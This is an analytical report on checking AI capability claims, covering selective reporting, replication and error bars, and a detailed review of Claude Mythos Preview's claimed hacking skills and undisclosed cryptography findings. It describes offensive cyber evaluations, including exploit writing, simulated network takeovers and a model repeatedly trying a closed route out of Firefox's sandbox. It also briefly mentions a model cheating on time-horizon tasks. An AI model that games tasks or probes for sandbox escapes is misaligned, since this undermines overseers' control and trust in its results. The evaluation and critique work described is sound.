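Suppose testers give a model 20 hacking tasks and ten attempts at each. The model has a 10% chance of success on every attempt. For any one task, the chances of zero, one, two and three successes are 0.349, 0.387, 0.194 and 0.057, so the chance of four or more is

1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 + 0.057) = 0.013

The chance that this happens on at least one of the 20 tasks is

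1 − (1 − 0.013)²⁰ ≈ 0.23

There is therefore about a 23% chance that the company can truthfully announce that its model succeeded in at least 40% of attempts at some task, which is four times the true rate. For a success rate of at least 30%, the chance is about 77%.

Adding a confidence interval wouldn't correct for choosing the task by its score, because the calculation assumes that the score didn't affect the choice. For four successes in ten attempts, a standard 95% interval runs from about 12% to 74%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. The company could correct for the selection by publishing the results for all 20 tasks or by running the chosen task again. In ten new attempts, the model would succeed about once on average.

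Selection can also make the model look weaker than it is. The chance of ten failures in a row is 35%, so the model would probably fail every attempt on about seven of the 20 tasks. A company that wanted to reassure people could list those seven tasks as beyond the model's abilities.

### First findings in the newspapers

*Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) examined 4,723 studies that linked diseases to risk factors such as smoking or a gene. Newspapers had covered 156 of them. The paper compared each of these 156 with a later meta-analysis, and counted it as confirmed if the two agreed and the original effect was no more than twice the size of the one in the meta-analysis.

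By this standard, 48.7% of the studies were confirmed. The figure was 34% for the first study of a question and 56% for later ones. These rates are probably too high, because the researchers chose the most statistically convincing result when a paper had several.

Newspapers covered 13.1% of first studies but only 2.4% of later ones, though they showed no clear preference for first studies when the risk was something readers could change, such as smoking. All 53 first studies they covered had found an effect, and they covered none of the 174 that had found no effect.

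Newspapers rarely reported corrections. Meta-analyses contradicted 35 of the 53 first studies, which had appeared in 234 newspaper articles. Only four articles reported that an earlier finding had failed, and all four were about a 2003 claim that a gene makes people more prone to depression after stressful events. Fifty articles had covered the original claim, and none covered the eleven later studies that failed to replicate it.

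Gonon and colleagues found much the same when they followed up the ten ADHD studies that newspapers covered most in the 1990s. Seven were the first to examine their question, and later research refuted or greatly weakened six of those. Newspapers covered the ten studies in 223 articles and 67 related studies in 57. Only one of those 57 articles mentioned that a famous finding had weakened.

One of the ten was a 1999 brain-scan study of six adults with ADHD and 30 without. It reported that a protein involved in dopamine signalling was 70% more abundant in those with ADHD. The Boston Globe's headline was "Brain scans seen as test in attention disorder". Eleven later studies and a meta-analysis did not support the finding.

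The two newspaper studies share some authors and some examples, and they count only articles that appeared soon after the research they covered. Journal prestige may also have influenced reporters, since the studies they covered tended to appear in more prominent journals. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*, by the same group as the 2017 study, recommends always describing a first finding to the public as tentative. Corrections can spread slowly in AI too. Some academic papers were still overstating the model's independence in the TaskRabbit run years after the Alignment Research Center published its fuller record.

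### What carries over to AI tests

The failure rates in these projects come from research on people, so they are not estimates of how many AI demonstrations are wrong. But small samples, selection and flexible analysis can distort AI results too, and how much they matter depends on the claim.

Repetition matters least for claims that something exists or can be done, because one verified success can settle them. It matters more for most findings in psychology and medicine, because these are about averages, which a single case can rarely settle.

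Measuring a success rate or comparing models reliably requires repeated trials. Suppose two models each have a 40% chance of success on every one of 50 tasks. If each tries every task once, there is more than a one-in-three chance that their scores will differ by at least 10 percentage points. A company that compares its new model with several rivals on several benchmarks will probably find some gaps of this size by chance.

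Claims of autonomy fall into both groups. A complete log can show that nobody helped the model in one run, but the claim that a model can do a job on its own implies that it will succeed again without help when someone else runs the test. In the TaskRabbit case, more runs without the researcher's hint would have shown whether the model could think of asking the worker to solve the login puzzle.

Running the same test again doesn't catch every error. The Open Science Collaboration points out that an alternative explanation for the original finding could also explain a successful replication. For example, a software fault that counts failures as successes will do so every time the test is run. For this reason, Gringras wants an independent team to repeat the study of scaffolds and safety scores with different software. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models in the study, was also the main model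 Gringras used to build the testing software. Leaving Opus out reduced the study's largest effect, the fall in safety scores under the map-reduce scaffold, from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

### Why AI tests are hard to repeat

Researchers can't repeat a study exactly, so they have to decide which features matter. The 2026 project gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president. AI testers face the same choice between the original model and the newest one. Retesting the original model shows whether the first report was right. Testing the newest one shows whether the capability exists now, but its success doesn't prove that an exaggerated claim about the older model was true.

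The original model may no longer be available, or a provider may serve a different one without the tester noticing at first. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, which left no results for Gemini 3 Pro on sycophancy. Another model in the study was listed by its provider as "mistral-large-latest", and anyone who uses that name later may get a newer model.

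Testers may also keep their prompts secret, as the Alignment Research Center did, and companies may restrict access to a model. Most outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview because the company kept the model from general release.

Even with access, outsiders may fail to reproduce a result because their elicitation is weaker. If testers repeated AISI's simulated attack on a company network with only 10 million tokens, too few for any model so far to complete it, they would probably see only failures and might wrongly accuse the first team of exaggerating. Replication teams in psychology often had larger samples than the original researchers, but an independent AI tester may have less money and less experience with the model than its developer.

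A failed replication is strong evidence against a claimed success rate only if the second team's tools and prompts were at least as good as the first team's and its token budget was at least as large. The second team can check its set-up by first running the model on tasks it is known to solve.

### Pre-registration

To pre-register a study, researchers publish their hypotheses, main outcome and planned analysis before they collect data. They can still change the plan, but readers can see what changed. Camerer and colleagues pre-registered all their replications.

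Gringras calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and the scaffold study shows what it can add. Gringras had registered a set of questions to measure sycophancy, then realised that they tested knowledge of facts about AI. Gringras introduced a new set in an addendum to the plan and kept the old questions as a separate check on factual recall. The paper also discloses a configuration error that halved the planned limit on the length of scaffolded answers. It confirms only one of its four specific predictions about individual benchmarks.

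Pre-registration made these mistakes easier for readers to see, though it did not prevent them. A developer could pre-register a hacking test by recording the tasks, number of attempts, token budget and scoring rules before running it.

Some demonstrations can't be planned, because red-teamers often find dangerous behaviour while looking for something else. An unplanned discovery can still support the claim that a model is capable of the behaviour. To estimate how often it happens, testers can then pre-register a new set of runs.

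### Error bars

Error bars show the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Bean and colleagues' review showed that most AI benchmarks are still reported without them.

Calculating them properly means accounting for answers that are not independent. In the scaffold study, up to six models answered each of 2,617 questions in four set-ups, and several models may get the same hard question wrong. Gringras therefore repeatedly drew whole questions at random, with all their answers, and recalculated the result each time.

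The study also used equivalence testing, which helps to distinguish a lack of evidence for an effect from evidence that the effect is small. Researchers first set a threshold below which they will ignore a difference, and Gringras chose 2 percentage points. The ReAct scaffold reduced the overall safety score by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from about 0.3 to 1.2. This effect was statistically significant, but the whole interval is below 2 points, so it was too small to matter by the study's own standard.

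This method would suit developers who say that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one. They would need to show that the interval rules out any increase large enough to matter.

Error bars can also show that a number is nearly useless. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.879, or from worthless to very good. Gringras concluded that such a score should not decide whether a company releases a model.

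### Trying many reasonable analyses

Researchers can also run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results, a method called specification curve analysis. METR did something similar on a small scale when it gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of counting cheating.

Gringras listed 29 choices that could affect the results and varied three of them in the main analysis: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat answers that the scoring program couldn't read. This produced 18 versions of the analysis, and the map-reduce scaffold had a significant effect in all of them.

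The result for the scaffold with a second, critical copy of the model was much less stable. The small fall in the safety score was significant in the main analysis, but not when Gringras left out GPT-5.2, the one model whose randomness setting testers could not control. In a broader exploratory analysis of five models, the same scaffold significantly improved safety in 74.2% of the 384 versions of the analysis. A reader who saw only one of these analyses could misjudge how certain the result was.

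Many of the versions use nearly the same data, and some may be less sensible than others, so the 74.2% is not the probability that the scaffold improves safety. Researchers still have to explain which choices best fit the question, preferably before they see the result of each choice.

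## What did the claims about Claude Mythos Preview establish?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Later evidence supports the company's claim that the model was far better than its predecessor at turning software flaws into working attacks. The model also found many real flaws, but it often rated them as more serious than reviewers later did. Nobody has shown how well it would do against a defended network. It is also unclear how much of its success at finding flaws came from the model itself rather than the software around it.

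### What Anthropic tested

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple scaffold in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet, then gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that was essentially a request to find a security flaw. The model could read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Each copy of the model worked on a different file, and the files the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws came first. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

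Nobody helped the model after the first prompt in the report's main examples, whereas a researcher had to get GPT-4 moving again in the TaskRabbit run. Although the scaffold was simple, searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the best-known flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A story that gave only the lower figure would make the search look hundreds of times cheaper than it was.

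The report's most striking comparison is of how well two models write exploits, which are working attacks that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had since repaired them. The researchers asked both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to write exploits for the unrepaired version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in another 29.

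If the two models made a similar number of attempts, chance can't explain that gap. But 181 is the number of successful attempts, so it may include several attacks on the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues don't give the exact number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

According to a footnote, the test left out Firefox's sandbox, which stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer, and other defences. Later in the report, Carlini and colleagues write that all the exploits they discuss worked "on the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled", which can't be true of the Firefox test. The comparison is good evidence of progress on one difficult step of an attack, but it doesn't show that the model could take over the computer of someone using an up-to-date Firefox.

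The report also describes attacks that did escape a browser's sandbox. Anthropic withheld the details because the flaws had not been fixed, and published only hashes of the documents, which would let it prove later that it had them. Its staff "worked with Mythos Preview" to make some of the browser attacks more severe, so those attacks were not entirely the model's own work.

Results on Linux were mixed. The model found flaws in the core of the operating system that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working attack. It did write attacks that gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. In a separate test on known Linux flaws, it chose 40 from a list of 100 and wrote working exploits for more than half. In a few cases it referred to published instructions for the attack.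 Because of this kind of contamination, Carlini and colleagues treat previously unknown flaws, often called zero-days, as better evidence.

The evidence about novices is much weaker. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training reportedly asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. There was no control group, and engineers at an AI company know far more about computers than most people do.

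### From 198 reports to "thousands"

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had identified thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, the top two levels. Human experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level of it in 98%. The researchers reasoned that if the remaining findings were similar, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

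Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review first, so the 198 reviewed reports were not a random sample. It didn't explain how representative they were or how many of them the model had rated high or critical. A random sample of that size would have been large enough for a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 93% around the 89%.

The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't be certain how serious the unreviewed flaws were. On the day the technical report came out, Anthropic also announced Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to the model. The announcement presented the report's projection as a finding. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, it claimed that the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities".

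### The headlines

Tom's Hardware put the number 198 in its headline, which gave readers the most important fact about how Anthropic had arrived at "thousands". The article also quoted Anthropic's admission that one of the flaws it had showcased was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

But the article understated other results. It said the model couldn't exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux, leaving out nearly a dozen successful attacks that started from an ordinary account. It also compared the claim of thousands of flaws with the ten programs that the model fully took control of. Those ten came from a separate test, so they aren't a corrected count of the flaws. The headline's "sales pitch" is stronger than the article's conclusion that the announcement was partly marketing and partly true.

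Other headlines left out how serious the flaws were. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) used the term "zero-day vulnerabilities" in its headline for 271 flaws in Firefox. The term is accurate if it means flaws that the software's maker didn't know about, but many readers associate it with flaws that criminals are already using. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* did include the main limitation of its evidence, the weak defences, in its title.

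### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

Critics argued that if cheaper, publicly available models could do the same work, there was less reason to restrict Mythos Preview. The best-known test came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* gave eight small or cheap models the relevant code for two of Anthropic's showcase flaws, with some explanation of what the code did. All eight recognised the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. Only one fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

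With that much help, the models only had to recognise the flaws, not search for them. They also raised many false alarms. When Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one correctly reported no flaw all three times. A model that reports a flaw whether or not there is one isn't much use to a programmer or an attacker. Fort acknowledged that the tests didn't show small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

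Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, then made the task harder in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by giving five models the whole file that contained each flaw. The models included Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and each had eight attempts per file. None gave a complete account of either flaw, though GPT-5.4 came close on the FreeBSD one in two attempts.

Semgrep's conclusion that the models couldn't find the flaws "without extremely revealing hints" is too strong. When the researchers narrowed the FreeBSD task to the one faulty function (a section of code that does a particular job), Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the nature of the flaw in all eight attempts. Narrowing the task this way is a considerable hint, but it doesn't give away the answer. Also, a model that failed all eight attempts on a whole file could still have a true success rate of up to about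 31%.

A third company, Vidoc Security, got better results by changing the scaffold. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model divided a file into sections, and a separate copy examined each one. Opus 4.6 found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three attempts at each. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw. Both models got only part of the answer on two of the five cases the company tested.

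Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts with Semgrep's whole-file prompt and found it in all three attempts with Vidoc's method. The sample is small, but it suggests that Semgrep's result depended heavily on elicitation. Vidoc's test skipped part of the search, because its researchers chose files they knew contained flaws.

AISLE later tried a fuller search. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that gives a cheap model every file in turn, with general advice about common kinds of flaw. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano found the FreeBSD flaw in two of three tests on the relevant file, and an open-weight model found it in all three. Neither flagged the repaired version. Fort makes no such claim for the OpenBSD flaw. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar repeated the FreeBSD search with two open-weight models on about 50 files. Both seemed to miss the flaw until another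 run cast doubt on that result.

The scanner also found flaws that nobody had reported, which is better evidence than rediscovering a famous one. It searched about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD and produced hundreds of possible flaws. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. Cheap models can therefore search usefully, but people or stronger models still have to check the results.

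None of these tests asked a model to build a working exploit and run it, although Anthropic had reported its largest improvement in exploit writing. Semgrep's *Mythos* also calls exploit writing a bigger advance than finding flaws. Anthropic hadn't claimed that only Mythos Preview could find serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had found them almost everywhere they looked, and urged companies to start searching with public models. The rebuttals weaken the popular idea that this kind of work needs a secret model, but they don't weaken the Firefox comparison.

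All the companies in this dispute have something to sell. Anthropic benefits if customers believe that the model matters most, while AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc benefit if they believe that the software around it matters more. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, counts three publicly recorded FreeBSD flaws for each company in one release cycle. The equal counts reveal little about how severe the flaws were or how much work it took to find them.

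Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos 15th of 17 at finding one type of flaw, in which a program gives users access to data that isn't theirs. But Semgrep used an AI judge to score Mythos and a fixed matching rule to score the others. Mythos was also looking for many kinds of flaw at once. The ranking is a reason to doubt that Mythos was best at everything, but the difference in scoring makes its exact rank unreliable.

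### One flaw in cURL, 271 in Firefox

Two software projects had very different experiences with the model. One was cURL, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), Anthropic offered the project access through the Linux Foundation. The access never arrived, so someone who already had it ran a scan and sent the project the results.

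The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, the cURL team accepted one, which was of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that the project's documentation already described, and the team considered the fifth an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it didn't class as security flaws, and hardly any of these were false alarms. Stenberg, cURL's founder, concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", but noted that this was only one project.

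SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that experts disagreed about what finding a single vulnerability meant. Some thought Anthropic had exaggerated, and others thought cURL was unusually secure. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in cURL over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone.

The security of cURL doesn't fully explain the short list, because the Mythos scan probably missed flaws that other people found within weeks. By late May, the team had confirmed twelve security flaws to fix in its next release, apparently including the one from the scan. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced 22 more, one of them "rather significant", though programmers may have introduced some of these after the scan.

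Mozilla's experience supported Anthropic's claims much more strongly. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes to the model 271 of the 423 security fixes Mozilla released in April, and about a third of another 111. In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The engineers usually give a high rating when a flaw causes a dangerous kind of crash, without trying to build an exploit, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone has a working attack. An attacker would normally need to combine several flaws to take over a computer. The engineers also saw the model repeatedly try one route out of the sandbox that an earlier redesign of Firefox had closed.

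Mozilla credits the large rise in fixes to both better models and better ways of using them. It had built its own scaffold, improved it while working with Opus 4.6, and then run it on many machines at once. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The 271 fixes are strong evidence that Mythos Preview could find many real flaws. They don't show how many Opus 4.6 would have found in the same search, because Mozilla didn't compare the two models with the same effort.

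The Firefox and cURL results are hard to compare because Firefox is far larger and received a long, customised search, while cURL received one scan from someone outside the project. Neither result is a good estimate of what the model would find in an average program.

### Independent tests and two versions of the model

AISI has no security product to sell, and it tested the model on complete attacks as well as single flaws. Its first results, published in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), show that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

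The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported this caveat along with the three successes.

In May, AISI published results for a newer version, also called Mythos Preview. It completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. The Decoder notes that no model, including the earlier version of Mythos, had completed the industrial attack before. With so few attempts, chance could account for part of the improvement, though the newer version did better on both tests.

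Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities" a month after its launch. But AISI's April results seem to come from an early snapshot, and the newer version seems to be the one Anthropic announced on April 7. If so, at least some of the month's apparent progress happened before the public had heard of the model, and anyone who used the April scores to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated was judging the launch version by a weaker one.

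Any lead Claude Mythos Preview had on these simulations was brief. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also gained full control of the company network in its best attempt.

### What happened to the thousands of flaws?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a fuller count on May 22, reporting that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most were in the partners' own software, so outsiders could check very few of them. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, reported 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

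The figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, were more detailed. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical. If the rest of the 6,202 were similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

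By then, Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which 75 had been repaired. It noted that maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and that some repair flaws without announcing it. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding to the work of overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

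In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), published in September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, compared Anthropic's claims with Anthropic's own public ledger. He found that only 2,736 of 26,153 claimed findings had reached the ledger, which listed 202 of them as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes at the time, and neither record included an explanation for the difference.

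Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real is compatible with the ledger having more withdrawals than fixes, which Garrity argued casts doubt on the claim. Withdrawn findings made up 9% of the ledger, and most of the others were still waiting for a repair. Garrity's complaint about the conflicting records is stronger, because outsiders can't check a total if its parts don't add up.

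By November 2, the totals on Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) had grown considerably.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

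These totals cover every Claude model that Anthropic used, so they don't measure Mythos Preview alone. Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. It considers the number of flaws repaired a more reliable sign of impact than the number judged real, though repairs take time. Only about 12% of the findings sent to maintainers were known to be repaired.

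A recent example from cURL shows that a finding can be real but unimportant. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's free scanning service sent the project 45 supposed security flaws in November. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but only five (11%) were security flaws by cURL's standards, which the project had recently tightened. Anthropic hadn't said which model the service used, so this is evidence about its method of finding flaws and not specifically about Mythos Preview.

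### Why the percentages don't match

The model's reported accuracy figures of 89% in April, 62.4% in May and 94.2% in November measure different things, so they don't show that its accuracy fell and then recovered.

| Figure | Findings covered | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 89% (April) | 198 reviewed reports | Experts chose exactly the same severity level as the model |
| 90.6% (May) | 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical | Reviewers judged the flaw real |
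| 62.4% (May) | The same 1,752 findings | Reviewers judged the flaw real and also high or critical |
| 91.5% and 51.3% (September) | Findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers | Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and maintainers 51.3% |
| 94.2% (November) | 6,376 reviewed findings of any severity, from all Claude models | Outside firms judged the flaw real |

Suppose a model rates 30 of 100 flaws as high and the rest as lower. Reviewers agree with all 70 lower ratings but only 19 of the high ones. They agree with the model in 89% of cases but confirm only 63% of its high ratings. April's 89% and May's 62.4% could therefore both describe the same model with no change in its accuracy.

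That may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic had sent its most severe findings for review first, so most of the 198 reports in April were probably rated high or critical. If nearly all of them were, reviewers gave exactly the same rating in about 89% of the serious cases. May's 62.4% would then be a real drop, and the April sample would have been a poor guide to the rest. Anthropic could resolve the question by publishing the ratings for the 198 reports.

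VulnCheck's figures are even less favourable. Garrity doesn't report how often Claude and the maintainers agreed on individual flaws, but the two totals give a range. Maintainers rated 51.3% of the flaws high or critical, and at most 8.5 percentage points of that could come from flaws that Claude had rated lower. Maintainers therefore confirmed between 47% and 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings.

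Maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which is a good reason to give their ratings more weight. But some maintainers may prefer to play down flaws in their own work. The comparison leaves out flaws that maintainers hadn't yet rated, so the final proportion may be different.

### Which claims held up?

| Original claim | Status | Main reason |
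|---|---|---|
| The model finds unknown flaws in important software | Confirmed | Mozilla and other maintainers repaired them |
| It writes exploits far better than Opus 4.6 | Confirmed | 181 successes against two, and outside tests agree |
| Experts usually agree with its severity ratings | Weakened | Reviewers and maintainers lowered many high ratings |
| It found thousands of high or critical flaws | Unresolved, probably true | Reviewers had checked under a third of the relevant open-source findings by May |
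| It can exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser | Unresolved | Much of the evidence is still secret |
| People without security training can use it to write sophisticated exploits | Unresolved | Anthropic gave anecdotes and no controlled trial |

The exploit claim rests mainly on Anthropic's own test, but others have found an improvement too. Anthropic quotes XBOW, a security company, calling the model "a significant step up" on XBOW's test of attacks on websites. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview came first on two academic tests of exploit writing, though the company had supported the development of both. AISI's simulations also suggest an improvement, though they don't measure exactly the same skill.

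The claim of thousands of serious flaws is close to being confirmed. By May, outside reviewers had confirmed 1,094 in open-source software. Mozilla's 180 and Cloudflare's 400 bring the total to about 1,700, if those companies' own ratings are right. Another 4,450 flaws that the model had rated high or critical were still waiting for review, and confirming one in ten of them would take the total past 2,000. Later reviews have probably done so, but the November dashboard can't confirm this because its totals combine different models and levels of severity.

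Anthropic's decision to restrict the model depended on these claims and on the assumption that a delay would give defenders time to repair their software. Mozilla used that time well, but by November open-source maintainers had repaired only a small share of the flaws reported to them. The delay helped some defenders, though the public record doesn't show whether it prevented any attacks.

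## How can a claim be checked when the evidence must stay secret?

Anthropic withheld the details of many flaws that Mythos Preview found because programmers hadn't repaired them yet. Full disclosure would have let any specialist check the company's claims, but it would also have helped attackers. Secrecy in such cases protects the public but also makes weak claims harder to detect.

Some alarming findings are safe to publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a new method for signing digital documents. The attack didn't affect any system in use, so publishing it carried little risk. When a finding does affect systems that people rely on, a company has to support its claim some other way, and every alternative proves less than full disclosure would.

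### Hashes and challenges

In April 2026, Anthropic published hashes of documents about attacks it couldn't yet describe. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody can in practice write a second document with the same hash. When the company releases a document, readers can compute its hash themselves. If the result matches the published hash, the company already had that exact text when it published the hash.

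A hash can reveal a secret that is easy to guess. If the document contained only the name of a faulty file, and the program had 35,000 files, an outsider could hash every name and look for the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before hashing it, then releasing the string and the document together.

A report that contains mistakes will still match its hash, so a match doesn't show that the report is correct. A dishonest company could also publish hashes of ten conflicting reports and later release only the one that turned out to be right. Readers therefore need to know how many hashes a company has published and when it will release the reports.

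For some attacks, a challenge set by outsiders is more convincing. Suppose a company says it can forge a certain kind of digital signature. A specialist creates a new pair of keys, keeps the private one, and sends the company the public one with a message to sign. If the company returns a valid signature, it almost certainly has a working attack, and it hasn't revealed its method.

The challenge reveals which kind of signature is vulnerable. It also doesn't help if the finding makes an attack faster but still far too slow to carry out. In that case, specialists have to check the mathematics. A computer-checked proof can help, but someone still has to check that it proves the right statement.

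### Delays, specialists and governments

Delayed disclosure works well for ordinary software flaws, which programmers can often repair within the usual 90 days. A fixed date also discourages exaggeration, since the company knows that specialists will soon read the details. Until then, though, outsiders have only the company's promise to publish them. By the time the details come out, newspapers may have lost interest, as they did with most of the failed replications in medicine.

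While the evidence must stay secret, a company can show it to specialists who agree not to disclose it. The outside reviewers of Mythos Preview's findings, for example, lowered many of its severity ratings. But the company usually decides what such reviewers see.

Government testers can publish their own accounts. AISI reported the Mythos 5 incident in August 2026, more than two months before Anthropic released its assessment of the model's conduct. AISI published a second report alongside that assessment, so readers could compare two analyses of the same incident.

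### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". One of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two descriptions, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both may be true, because an attack that only a rich government could carry out might endanger military secrets without putting most people's bank accounts at risk.

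The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery "is new" and "is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, but would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They also didn't say how much the models had contributed.

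| Claim in the statement | Outside support |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses are real and affect cryptography in use | The NCSC agreed, and US agencies issued a warning about them |
| They are not an immediate threat to the public | The NCSC agreed, and the three US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat |
| They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers | US agencies are urging a faster move to those standards, which suggests that they agree |
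| The two companies found them separately | None beyond the companies' word |

The NCSC's confirmation is valuable because the agency has expert staff and doesn't sell AI models. But it learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Martin doesn't mention any British test of the attack. The British and American statements may therefore be based on the same analysis.

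The companies could have offered a little more without weakening security. For example, each could have published a hash of its technical findings combined with a random string, so that readers could later confirm that it hadn't revised them. The companies also set no date for releasing the details. A long delay may be justified, since the weaknesses are in the mathematics and organisations will have to replace the algorithms. Britain aims to move its highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030.

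### What the press and the public added

The missing details led to speculation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes online rumours that RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect much of the internet, had been completely broken and that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. It was also unclear at first whether the government's warning concerned a paper on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had published two days earlier. The NCSC and the companies later said it didn't.

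Some headlines credited the models with discoveries that the companies had attributed to researchers testing models. Examples are ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) and MacDonald's *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption* (2026). The models may well have done most of the work, but the TaskRabbit run shows how much difference undisclosed human help can make.

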